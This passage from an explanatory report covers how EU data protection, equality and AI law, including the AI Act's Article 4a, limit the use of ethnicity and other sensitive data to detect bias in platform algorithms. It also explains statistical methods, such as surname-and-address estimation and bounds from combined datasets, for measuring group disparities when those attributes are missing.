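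Proxies are even harder to classify, because platforms hold them for ordinary reasons. If the Court's words about indirect disclosure covered every surname and postcode, almost any customer list would fall under the ban. Under the Board's 2021 guidelines, location data showing a single visit to a place of worship is generally not special category data in itself, but can become so in combination with other data or because of the purpose for which a company uses it. By the same reasoning, a platform could keep surnames for its user accounts, and Article 9 would apply once it used them to estimate ethnicity. This is hard to reconcile with *Meta*, where the Court said that the company's aim was irrelevant.

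The GDPR does not cover group totals that do not relate to an identifiable person. "100 of the 400 users in group B saw the advertisement" is normally such a total. But if the auditor produced it by first assigning each user to a group, that assignment was processing of personal data. An auditor can avoid this step by comparing districts, for example by checking whether fewer users see the advertisement where the census records a larger minority population. This would probably fall outside Article 9 as long as the auditor does not use a district's 30% minority share to give each resident a 30% probability of belonging to the minority.

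| What the platform or auditor does | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Asks users for their ethnicity | Yes |
| Labels individual users with an inferred ethnicity | Very likely, even if the label is wrong |
| Stores a probability for each user | Probably, but the Court has set no threshold |
| Keeps surnames only to run user accounts | Unsettled |
| Compares districts using census totals | Probably not |
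| Publishes totals from which nobody can identify a person | No |

### The conflict with equality law

EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, even when it is unintended. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. If a platform shows a job advertisement to 40% of one ethnic group and 25% of another, the gap could therefore be unlawful even though the platform never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

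Statistics are often the best evidence of such a disadvantage. The preamble to the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 mentions them as one way to prove indirect discrimination. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how many people of each ethnic origin applied or were selected, and the employer or platform may not know either, because the GDPR restricts the collection of such data.

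Two of the Court's judgments help claimants somewhat, though neither gives them access to data that nobody has collected. In Case C-415/10, *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a national court may take into account a refusal to provide any information. In Case C-274/18, *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), which concerned sex discrimination, it held that claimants need not produce specific statistics that are impossible or difficult for them to obtain.

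The GDPR and the equality directives do not strictly contradict each other, since the directives do not oblige companies to record ethnicity or religion. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) observes that the GDPR also aims partly to prevent discrimination. A company that does not know a person's religion cannot deliberately hold it against them, which *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* calls "preventive protection against discrimination". This protection works well against a prejudiced recruiter but does little against a model that disadvantages the same people through their postcode, and the missing data makes that disadvantage harder to find.

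According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), organisations that follow data protection law may in practice lack the data they need for debiasing. The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook's job advertisements largely avoided this problem because they concerned gender, which Article 9 does not cover. A similar case about ethnicity would be much harder to prove.

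### Did the GDPR need another exception?

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, set out the arguments for and against an exception for testing AI systems. The Dutch article is based on their 2023 English article, published before the AI Act. There they concluded that the GDPR in many circumstances prohibits organisations from using special category data to prevent AI discrimination, because consent is often invalid and the exceptions for public interest, research and statistics need a law that in most cases did not exist.

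The main argument in favour is that an organisation needs the sensitive attribute to identify proxies for it. Van Bekkum illustrates this with an invented government agency that looks for fraud among students who receive a higher grant for living away from their parents. Its system uses the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home, any of which could be correlated with ethnicity. To check, the agency needs data on its own students' ethnicity, because postcode statistics describe the general population. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggested in 2023 that people might trust AI systems more if organisations tested them for discrimination.

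The first argument against collecting this data is privacy, since many people do not want a company to keep a record of their religion or sexual orientation, whatever the reason. Such a record can leak, and a later owner or government could use it for another purpose. Organisations might also claim to be testing for discrimination in order to collect data they want for something else. Even with the data, an organisation may be unable or unwilling to correct the bias it finds.

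The last objection is weaker than the others, since an audit can help regulators and claimants even if the company does not know how to repair its model. The risks of leaks and misuse are real but depend on how the exception works. A single test on a small sample, run by an independent body that then deletes the data, creates much less risk than a permanent ethnicity field in every user account. The case for an exception is strongest where other evidence is unavailable. Collecting everyone's religion would be hard to justify if a few thousand volunteers or a comparison of districts could answer the question.

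### The British exception for monitoring equality

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exception of the type discussed above. Organisations may process certain special category data without consent if this is necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups in order to promote or maintain it. The exception covers racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not political opinions or trade union membership.

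The organisation may not use the data for measures or decisions about a particular person, and the processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. People can demand in writing that the organisation stop processing their data for this purpose. The organisation must also keep a policy document explaining how it follows the data protection principles and how long it retains the data.

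A platform could therefore use the exception to measure a statistical parity gap between ethnic groups. It could hardly use the exception to apply Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs, because those affect decisions about particular people. The exception also covers comparisons of pay or promotion, since it is not confined to AI. Its wording does not distinguish between data people provided and data the organisation inferred, but inferring ethnicity would still have to be necessary, which is harder to show if the organisation could ask people directly.

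### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Legislators dealt with its AI part separately, and the resulting amendment to the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The data part, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation and has not changed Article 9 so far.

The Commission's proposal adds two exceptions to the ban in Article 9, one for biometric data that people use to confirm their own identity and one for developing and operating AI systems. According to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, the AI exception would apply only if a company does not aim to process special category data but some remain in its data anyway. For example, a developer who trains a model on millions of public posts will include some that mention an illness.

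The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that they kept the AI exception narrow. Special category data may be present only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

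This exception would not help a fairness auditor who asks users for their ethnicity or infers it from their friends, because the auditor is processing special category data on purpose. The duty to delete could even hinder an audit, because a platform that discovered users' ethnicity in its training data could not rely on this exception to keep the information and check for bias. It would need a different exception, such as the one in the AI Act.

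Other parts of the Council's position could matter more for audits. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. This would mainly affect data outside Article 9, so using gender or age to test a model could become easier to justify. A new Article 25a concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the codes. An independent auditor might then be able to examine a coded table without being subject to the GDPR, while one working on the platform's behalf would still be subject to it. The rule may help little with social networks, because a person's pattern of ties can be distinctive enough to identify them.

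The Council rejected the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily count as personal for every organisation merely because someone could use it to identify a person. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that an early Council draft also dropped the proposed definition of scientific research, which might have affected the audits that qualify for the research exception.

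In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2026, Latvia objected that the AI exception would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises negotiating positions, including a demand to clarify what "incidental or residual" processing means. The definition matters for social networks because posts, group memberships and friendships reveal special category data so often that developers should expect to find it.

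The privacy organisation noyb, founded by Schrems, directs most of its criticism at Article 88bis. In its statement *AI* of 23 October 2026, it calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that AI companies would automatically have a legitimate interest that overrides users' rights, even for data that people entered on social media decades ago. The safeguards that the Council mentions, including the right to object, already apply without the new article. KIberblick, however, expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because legitimate interest under Article 6 requires it. If the text became law unchanged, the courts would probably have to settle the question.

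*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's agreement. Germany's reported objections concerned the protection of trade secrets and the rules on cookies, so its vote does not mean that it wanted stricter rules for AI. According to noyb's *KI*, published in September, Germany had asked to restrict people's rights to information and correction when AI companies use their data.

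The European Parliament must still adopt its own position before it negotiates a final text with the Council and the Commission. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related privacy rules for electronic communications, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but that date may slip. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

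## What does the AI Act now permit for detecting bias?

Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act has allowed platforms to process special category data, such as users' ethnicity or religion, to find and correct bias in their AI systems. They do not need users' consent, but they must follow strict safeguards and show that less sensitive data would not be enough. The permission relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. Audits by gender or age do not need this permission, because neither is special category data.

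### The exception in the 2024 Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. A social network that builds and runs its own recommendation software is usually both.

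Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures against the biases they find. Article 10(5) let providers process special category data only as far as this work strictly required.

Before legislators replaced this exception, Van Bekkum analysed it and found that it left out many cases of discrimination. Deployers could not use it, although discrimination often depends on where and how an organisation uses a system. It also covered only biases in the datasets, not those from the design of the algorithm or the behaviour of its users.

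Van Bekkum's example is Breeze, a Dutch dating app that recommended people based on likes from similar users. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze may, and must, change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Correcting the dataset might not have been enough, since the bias could have come from users' preferences. The AI Act's exception would not have helped Breeze, because it covers only high-risk systems and dating apps are not high-risk.

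The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026, and inserted Article 4a.

### What Article 4a allows

Article 4a(1) keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. This wider group may process special category data only if strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

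According to Recital 9, in the regulation's preamble, the reason for the permission is that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, since it protects people from discrimination and other harm. Both providers and deployers can cause bias, and systems outside the high-risk list can be biased too. The recital's example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which can keep certain groups from using public services. The original safeguards apply to the wider group, according to the recital, so that the permission complies with Article 9(2)(g) GDPR.

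Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- (b) The organisation sets technical limits on re-use and protects the data with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
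- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so a social network can leave its friend suggestions unchecked for ethnic bias without breaching it. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess every year how their systems affect fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, but it does not prescribe an audit by ethnicity.

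Unlike the old exception, Article 4a(2) does not refer to training, validation and testing data. It could therefore cover bias that comes from an algorithm's design or its users' choices, and a company like Breeze could probably rely on it. Article 4a(1) still refers to the duties in Article 10, so providers of high-risk systems may have less freedom than other providers. A network that also deploys its own high-risk system could perhaps avoid this difficulty by relying on Article 4a(2) as a deployer.

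A platform also needs a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR. For the old exception, van Bekkum considered legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 obliges providers to examine their data. Article 4a(2) creates no obligation, so a platform relying on it would probably have to use legitimate interest, which gives users a right to object. Van Bekkum warns that the data may become unrepresentative if too many people object. Objections would then distort an audit in the same way as blank profile fields.

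### Friend suggestions, feeds and job advertisements

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Its employment category includes systems intended for recruitment or selection, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". Which paragraph applies to a network's system depends on whether that system is classified as high-risk.

| System | High-risk? | Permission for the provider | Permission for the deployer |
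|---|---|---|---|
| Friend suggestions | No | Article 4a(2) | Article 4a(2) |
| Feed ranking | Usually not | Article 4a(2) | Article 4a(2) |
| Targeted job advertisements | Yes, if recruitment is an intended purpose | Article 4a(1) | Article 4a(2) |
| Candidate search for recruiters | Yes | Article 4a(1) | Article 4a(2) |

Job advertisements are the hardest to classify. A tool that a professional network sells to employers is clearly for recruitment. A general system that delivers all kinds of advertisements, including those for jobs, may not be, and the network could argue that recruitment is not its purpose. But a network that offers job advertising as a separate category knows that employers use the system to recruit. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people, as targeted advertising does.

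The network may test its job advertisements for ethnic bias whichever side is right. If the system is not high-risk, Article 4a(2) permits the test. The classification matters more for whether the network will have to examine its data for bias.

Feed ranking would be high-risk if a network intended it to influence how people vote. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final Act left them out.

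The network has to show that the suspected bias in its friend suggestions could have one of the effects named in Article 4a(2). This is easiest for ethnicity, because EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in services offered to the public. The equality directives cover religion and sexual orientation only in employment, so for these the network would have to point to a likely harm to fundamental rights instead. It will struggle to justify recording anyone's religion if it only suspects that Catholics see slightly fewer holiday photographs than Protestants.

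Article 4a also covers only AI systems and models. Van Bekkum notes that the Act seems to exclude traditional rule-based software, though this can depend on context. A rule that ranks possible friends by the number of mutual friends might therefore fall outside the permission, even though it can disadvantage pairs from different groups.

### Does imputed data count as "other data"?

Condition (a) requires a platform to use other data if they would be effective. Ethnicity that a platform estimates from surnames or friends, instead of asking users, is very likely special category data too under the Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9 GDPR. If so, the platform would need the permission in Article 4a to impute ethnicity, and imputation would not count as using other data.

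Census totals used to compare districts would count as other data, and so would synthetic data, meaning artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones. But Van Bekkum points out that a provider can create representative synthetic data only from a sample of real data, and may need the exception to process that sample.

Synthetic data also lack whatever the sample lacks. In the example of 1,000 users, the gap disappeared among those who disclosed their group, so synthetic records modelled on them would not show it either.

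If other data are not enough, the platform must still choose between asking users for their ethnicity and inferring it. Survey answers are also special category data, so condition (a) does not settle the choice, but the requirement of strict necessity may. Van Bekkum interprets that requirement in light of the Court's case law, under which an organisation must define its aim precisely and choose the least intrusive suitable measure. A voluntary survey lets users stay silent, while imputation assigns an ethnicity to people who may have deliberately withheld it. A platform would therefore have a stronger case for imputation if it could first show that a survey gives misleading results.

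Strict necessity also limits how many people the platform may include. Van Bekkum suggests a sample will often be enough. With 2,000 randomly chosen people from each group, an auditor could measure the 15-point gap to within about 3 points in 19 out of 20 cases, even on a platform with 100 million users. This assumes the auditor knows everyone's group correctly.

The GDPR's accuracy principle is a further obstacle to imputation. Van Bekkum describes a long debate over whether people should state their own ethnicity or others may assign it by fixed criteria, and considers both approaches compatible with human rights. In the discrimination case *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), the Court held that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin. A label based only on a surname is hard to reconcile with that ruling.

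### Can outside auditors see the data?

Read literally, condition (d) prevents a platform from showing the data even to an auditor it has hired. The AI Act does not define "other party", the term used in this condition. One could argue that the term excludes an auditor who works only on the platform's instructions, since the GDPR distinguishes such processors from third parties, but the two laws use different terms. A cautious platform would have its own staff assign users to groups and give the auditor only the resulting counts. The auditor could then recalculate every gap but not check whether the platform had put people in the right groups.

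A campaign group or university that investigates a network on its own initiative cannot rely on Article 4a, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the network's system. It would need consent or another exception, such as the one for research.

Public authorities have more power. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems belonging to very large platforms. It may order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, and may appoint independent auditors. The regulation does not specify how condition (d) applies to these auditors, although a supervisor could hardly check compliance with Article 4a without access to the data. National equality bodies may also request documentation through the supervising authority, and this documentation could include the platform's reasons for needing special category data.

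Condition (d) restricts the data a platform passes on more clearly than the data it receives. Van Bekkum reads it as ruling out entire data-sharing platforms, but believes a provider may still obtain anonymised data from organisations that collected the data lawfully, such as national statistics offices.

The condition also makes it harder for providers and deployers to work together. Suppose an employer finds candidates through a network's search tool and collects their ethnicity under Article 4a(2). The employer could not pass those records to the network, even though it is the network that can change the model. Van Bekkum called for mandatory cooperation between separate providers and deployers. Article 4a permits both to look for bias but does not require them to cooperate.

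### Does deletion prevent repeated audits?

Van Bekkum concluded that the old exception did not allow continuous monitoring, since it mentioned only bias detection and correction. The Commission's 2021 draft had also included "bias monitoring", which supports this reading. Article 4a keeps the narrower wording and the duty to delete the data. A social network therefore cannot use it to keep a permanent ethnicity field in every account and check for gaps between groups each week.

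Separate audits are easier to justify. Article 4a does not limit their number, and bias can return after a correction. For example, friend suggestions lead to new ties, which become training data for the next version of the model. Article 4a(2) mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. A social network could argue that a retrained model needs a new audit, with new data and a new explanation of why that data is necessary. It could also keep the group totals from earlier audits for comparison, provided nobody can identify a person from them.

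Deletion is a greater burden for a platform that surveys users about sensitive attributes than for one that infers them. After deleting survey answers, the platform has to ask again, and different people may respond. A platform that deletes inferred labels can recalculate them from surnames and friends at any time if it still has the imputation model, so deleting them gives users little protection unless the platform also restricts use of the model.

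The rule also affects the choice of debiasing method. A platform that used Lu and colleagues' method could delete the data after training the model. If it instead used Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs for each ethnic group, deleting the data would end the correction.

### Guessing from profile photographs

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A platform therefore may not use software to guess users' race from the faces in their profile photographs, even for a fairness audit. Article 4a, which lifts the GDPR's ban on using special category data, does not lift this ban.

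The ban does not cover gender, age or disability, so software that estimates gender from faces is not automatically unlawful. However, the Act lists biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as a high-risk use, so the audit tool could itself be a high-risk system. The ban also does not apply to estimates from names or friendships, or to a person who records their impressions of photographs. The GDPR still applies to the resulting labels.

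The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This could help a developer check whether the training photographs for a face recognition system include enough people of each race. If the exception also covered collections of profile photographs, as an auditor might argue, platforms could easily evade the ban by calling their user accounts a dataset.

### The ban on sensitive advertising profiles

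The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. The ban has no exception for consent or debiasing, though it does not apply to small companies. It covers only advertisements, so it does not restrict bias corrections to friend suggestions or the ranking of ordinary posts.

A network may therefore measure whether a job advertisement reaches an ethnic minority less often, but it may not close the gap by selecting more people based on their ethnicity. If the groups in the 1,000-user example were ethnic, using recorded or inferred ethnicity to pick 60 more members of group B would breach the ban.

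The network could instead use ethnicity during training to make the model rely less on proxies, and then delete the ethnicity data. There is a good argument that this complies with the ban, because the finished model would not use anyone's ethnicity to choose an audience. But under the Court's broad reading of special category data, profiling people by their friends or the pages they like may be a problem whether or not the model is debiased.

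The ban does not prevent a platform from using adults' gender or age to correct an advertisement's audience, although equality law still applies. For minors, the Digital Services Act prohibits all advertising based on profiling with their personal data.

### What the data protection authorities wanted

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presented the extension as a way to make it easier to comply with data protection law. The draft weakened the requirement of strict necessity, so that processing only had to be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others.

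The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded on 20 January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, since no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might harm people. They also accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the processing needed to find it. But they asked legislators to limit the permission more clearly to prevent abuse.

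| What the authorities recommended | What legislators adopted |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity for all systems | Both paragraphs require it |
| Limit use outside high-risk systems to sufficiently serious risks | Article 4a(2) lists the relevant harms but sets no explicit threshold of seriousness |
| Give specific examples of systems that are not high-risk | Recital 9 mentions tools for assessing permit and licence applications |
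| Clarify whether the wider permission also creates a duty | Article 4a(2) states that it does not |

The missing threshold is the most important difference. Without one, two platforms that suspect the same small gap in friend suggestions could disagree about whether they may collect ethnicity data to investigate it.

The authorities also stressed that data protection regulators are the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. A very large network will therefore deal with those regulators about its use of ethnicity data and with the AI Office about its other duties under the AI Act.

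### Criticism from both sides

Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) argued that the original exception was too narrow because it effectively barred organisations from using sensitive data to find bias in systems outside the high-risk category, although those systems can discriminate too. The technology industry association CCIA Europe welcomed the extension, according to Niestadt's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

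According to the same briefing, the European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about allowing the processing for all AI systems. The Standing Committee of European Doctors asked legislators to restore the strict necessity requirement, and they did, but this addresses only part of BEUC's concern. Article 4a does not require a platform to get a regulator's approval before it starts, so the platform initially decides whether the processing is necessary, and a regulator might not examine its reasons until much later.

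Another risk is that few companies will use the permission. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recalls an earlier argument that, without institutional reform, authorities would read the Digital Omnibus's new exemptions as narrowly as they had read existing law. If that happens with Article 4a, a cautious platform may decide the legal risk is not worth taking, especially since Article 4a(2) does not oblige it to look for bias.

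### When the duties begin

Article 4a already applies, but the duty to examine data for bias will apply only from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The original date for recruitment systems was 2 August 2026. According to Recital 9, the permission came first so that providers could prepare. The EDPB and EDPS had expressed concern about the effect of a delay on fundamental rights.

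The high-risk rules will apply to a recruitment system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act does not define precisely how large the change must be, so social networks that update their models frequently may not know when the rules begin to apply.

The EDPB and the Commission announced joint guidelines, planned for 2026, on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. The Commission also planned guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which could clarify whether general advertising systems that deliver job advertisements count as high-risk. According to van Bekkum, the Commission has asked the European standards organisations for a standard on detecting and addressing bias, including discrimination through proxies.

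## How well do names, places and other proxies stand in for the missing attribute?

Where a census links names and places to ethnicity, an auditor can estimate from surnames and addresses how many members of each group use a platform. Estimating how differently the platform treats those groups is harder. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, tested the usual method on voters in North Carolina, whose race is on record. The share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and white voters, but the method estimated a difference of 24.1. Better methods can reduce such errors or give a range for the true gap, but most need assumptions that an auditor can check only with some people's real attributes.

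### Estimating ethnicity from a surname and an address

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers have used it widely to study racial disparities in care, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement. For each group, BISG multiplies two numbers:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

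The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, taken from a Census Bureau table of surnames. The second is the share of the group's whole population that lives in that place. The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. A user with this surname lives in a district that is home to 4% of all members of A but 1% of all members of B.

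- Group A: 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016
- Group B: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006
- Probability of B: 0.006 / (0.016 + 0.006) = 27%

On the surname alone, the user probably belongs to B. With the address, the user probably belongs to A.

The formula assumes that within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption can fail when a group is broad. The US census counts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Korean origin as Asian. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

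The census tables also have to match the people in the audit. If a social network is more popular with one group than another, national figures are the wrong starting point. McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national group shares with those of the study population, if the auditor knows them.

Even so, several studies have found BISG's probabilities to be fairly well calibrated: among people given a 27% probability of belonging to group B, about 27% do. Calibration makes the estimated size of each group roughly right, but it does not identify the members. The auditor therefore cannot see whether the platform treats that 27% differently from the other 73%.

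### Counting people by likeliest group or by probability

An auditor can use the 27% estimate in two ways. The first is to assign each person to their most likely group, so this user counts as a full member of A. Some auditors set a higher threshold, such as 80%, and leave out everyone below it. The second is to weight people by probability, so the user counts as 0.73 of a person in A and 0.27 of a person in B. Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that LinkedIn uses weighting by default.

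Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain the errors of both methods in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using an invented lender and two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. Group A has 70 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The first two rows below are the paper's examples, and the last two apply the same calculation to lenders that favour group A. All gaps are in percentage points.

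| Approval rates (rich, poor neighbourhood) | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 100%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A 70%, 20%; B 80%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| A 80%, 30%; B 70%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| A 80%, 80%; B 40%, 40% | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |

In the first row, the likeliest-group method counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as a member of A. It therefore attributes the approvals of 30 members of B to A, and the rejections of 30 members of A to B, so the gap grows from 40 points to 100. In the last row, where an applicant lives doesn't affect the decision. Putting people in the wrong group then mixes the two groups, and the gap shrinks.

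Chen and colleagues prove that the error of the likeliest-group method always comes from two sources: differences between places for members of the same group, and differences between groups in the same place. The two can add up or partly cancel out, so an auditor without the real attributes usually can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The weighted estimate has only one source of error. It gives everybody in a neighbourhood that neighbourhood's average approval rate, whatever their group. In the second row, the averages are 73% and 27%, although members of B actually have rates of 80% and 30%. The method therefore estimates B's overall rate as 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 27% = 40.8%, when the true rate is 45%. In general, for a large sample:

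weighted rate for B − true rate for B = −E[Cov(1(s = B), ŷ | z)] / P(s = B)

Here z stands for the proxies, and 1(s = B) is 1 for members of B and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of B do better than other people with the same proxies, and negative if they do worse. When B does worse overall, the weighted method understates the gap if B also does worse than other people with the same proxies (last two rows), and overstates it if B does better than them (second row).

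The weighted estimate is unbiased if, among people with the same proxies, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The first row meets this condition. Chen and colleagues point out that the condition always holds when a model makes the decision and the proxies include everything the model uses. A system that delivers job advertisements uses far more than surnames and districts, so the condition may not hold in a BISG audit of it. The auditor could add the system's other inputs as proxies, but would then need data that link all of them to ethnicity.

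Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only the applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. The likeliest-group method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of unclassified applicants, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the likeliest-group method could err in either direction, depending on the threshold. An auditor therefore can't assume that the error runs in the same direction for every group.

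Many audits use regression to separate the effect of race from that of income or other factors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds, however, that if an auditor enters estimated race as a category, the result for each group is a weighted mixture of several groups' effects. It recommends treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

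The weighted method assumes that race makes no difference among people with the same surname and address. McCartan and colleagues propose a correction that instead assumes the surname makes no difference among people of the same race in the same place. If people with surnames common among Black Americans register as Democrats more often than their neighbours, the correction attributes the difference to race. In North Carolina, it raised the estimated gap from 24.1 to 48.5 points, much closer to the true 54.6. The assumption seems more plausible for many outcomes, but it fails if a decision depends on the name itself, as when a recruiter rejects applicants with foreign-sounding surnames.

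### When outcomes and attributes are in separate datasets

An audit by proxy combines a platform's data on who saw an advertisement and where they live with census counts of each group in those places. Neither dataset shows which group a given viewer belongs to. Suppose the 1,000 users from the earlier example live in two districts.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 |
| Members of A (census) | 400 | 200 |
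| Members of B (census) | 100 | 300 |
| Saw the advertisement (platform) | 200 | 140 |

In the north, at least 100 of the 200 viewers must belong to A, because only 100 residents belong to B. All 200 could belong to A. In the south, the number of viewers from A can be anything from 0 to 140. The total number of viewers from A, v, is therefore between 100 and 340, and the statistical parity gap is

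v / 600 − (340 − v) / 400 = v / 240 − 0.85

This gives a range from −43.3 to +56.7 points. The true gap is 15 points, but the data do not show which group sees the advertisement more often. The districts help a little, because without them the lower end would be −85 points.

A better proxy helps much more. Suppose a combination of names and addresses sorts the users into 600 people, of whom 570 belong to A, and 400 people, of whom 370 belong to B. If 236 people in the first set and 104 in the second saw the advertisement, then v, the number of people in A who saw it, must be between 206 and 266. The gap is then between 0.8 and 25.8 percentage points, so group A must have the higher rate.

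In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) derived these bounds and similar ones for the equal opportunity gap. They proved that no method can give a narrower range from the same two datasets without further assumptions, even with unlimited data. The range shrinks to a single value only if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome.

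Their two case studies show how much the results depend on the proxy. The first used 14,903 US mortgage applications, with the applicant's county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but also zero. Adding income to county hardly narrowed the range.

The second concerned an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The data covered 4,891 patients, and the proxies were genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. These proxies were good enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended it less often for Asian patients than for others. Few social networks have a proxy for ethnicity that is nearly as informative.

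*Beyond Internal Data* lists possible combinations of the two datasets and calculates the gap for each. Its 25,000 simulated audits each involved three yes-or-no variables. The range of possible gaps always contained the true parity gap, but was 57 points wide on average. Using the average of the possible gaps as an estimate was almost exactly right across the simulations as a whole, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In individual audits, however, the error had a standard deviation of 15 points, as large as the whole gap in the example of the 1,000 users.

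An auditor who can only estimate a wide range for a disparity can still sometimes tell whether a model exceeds a legal or customary limit. In one experiment on US income records, every possible ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, the threshold in the American rule of thumb for discrimination. The auditor could therefore conclude that the model failed the threshold without knowing the exact ratio.

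### Race and tax audits in the United States

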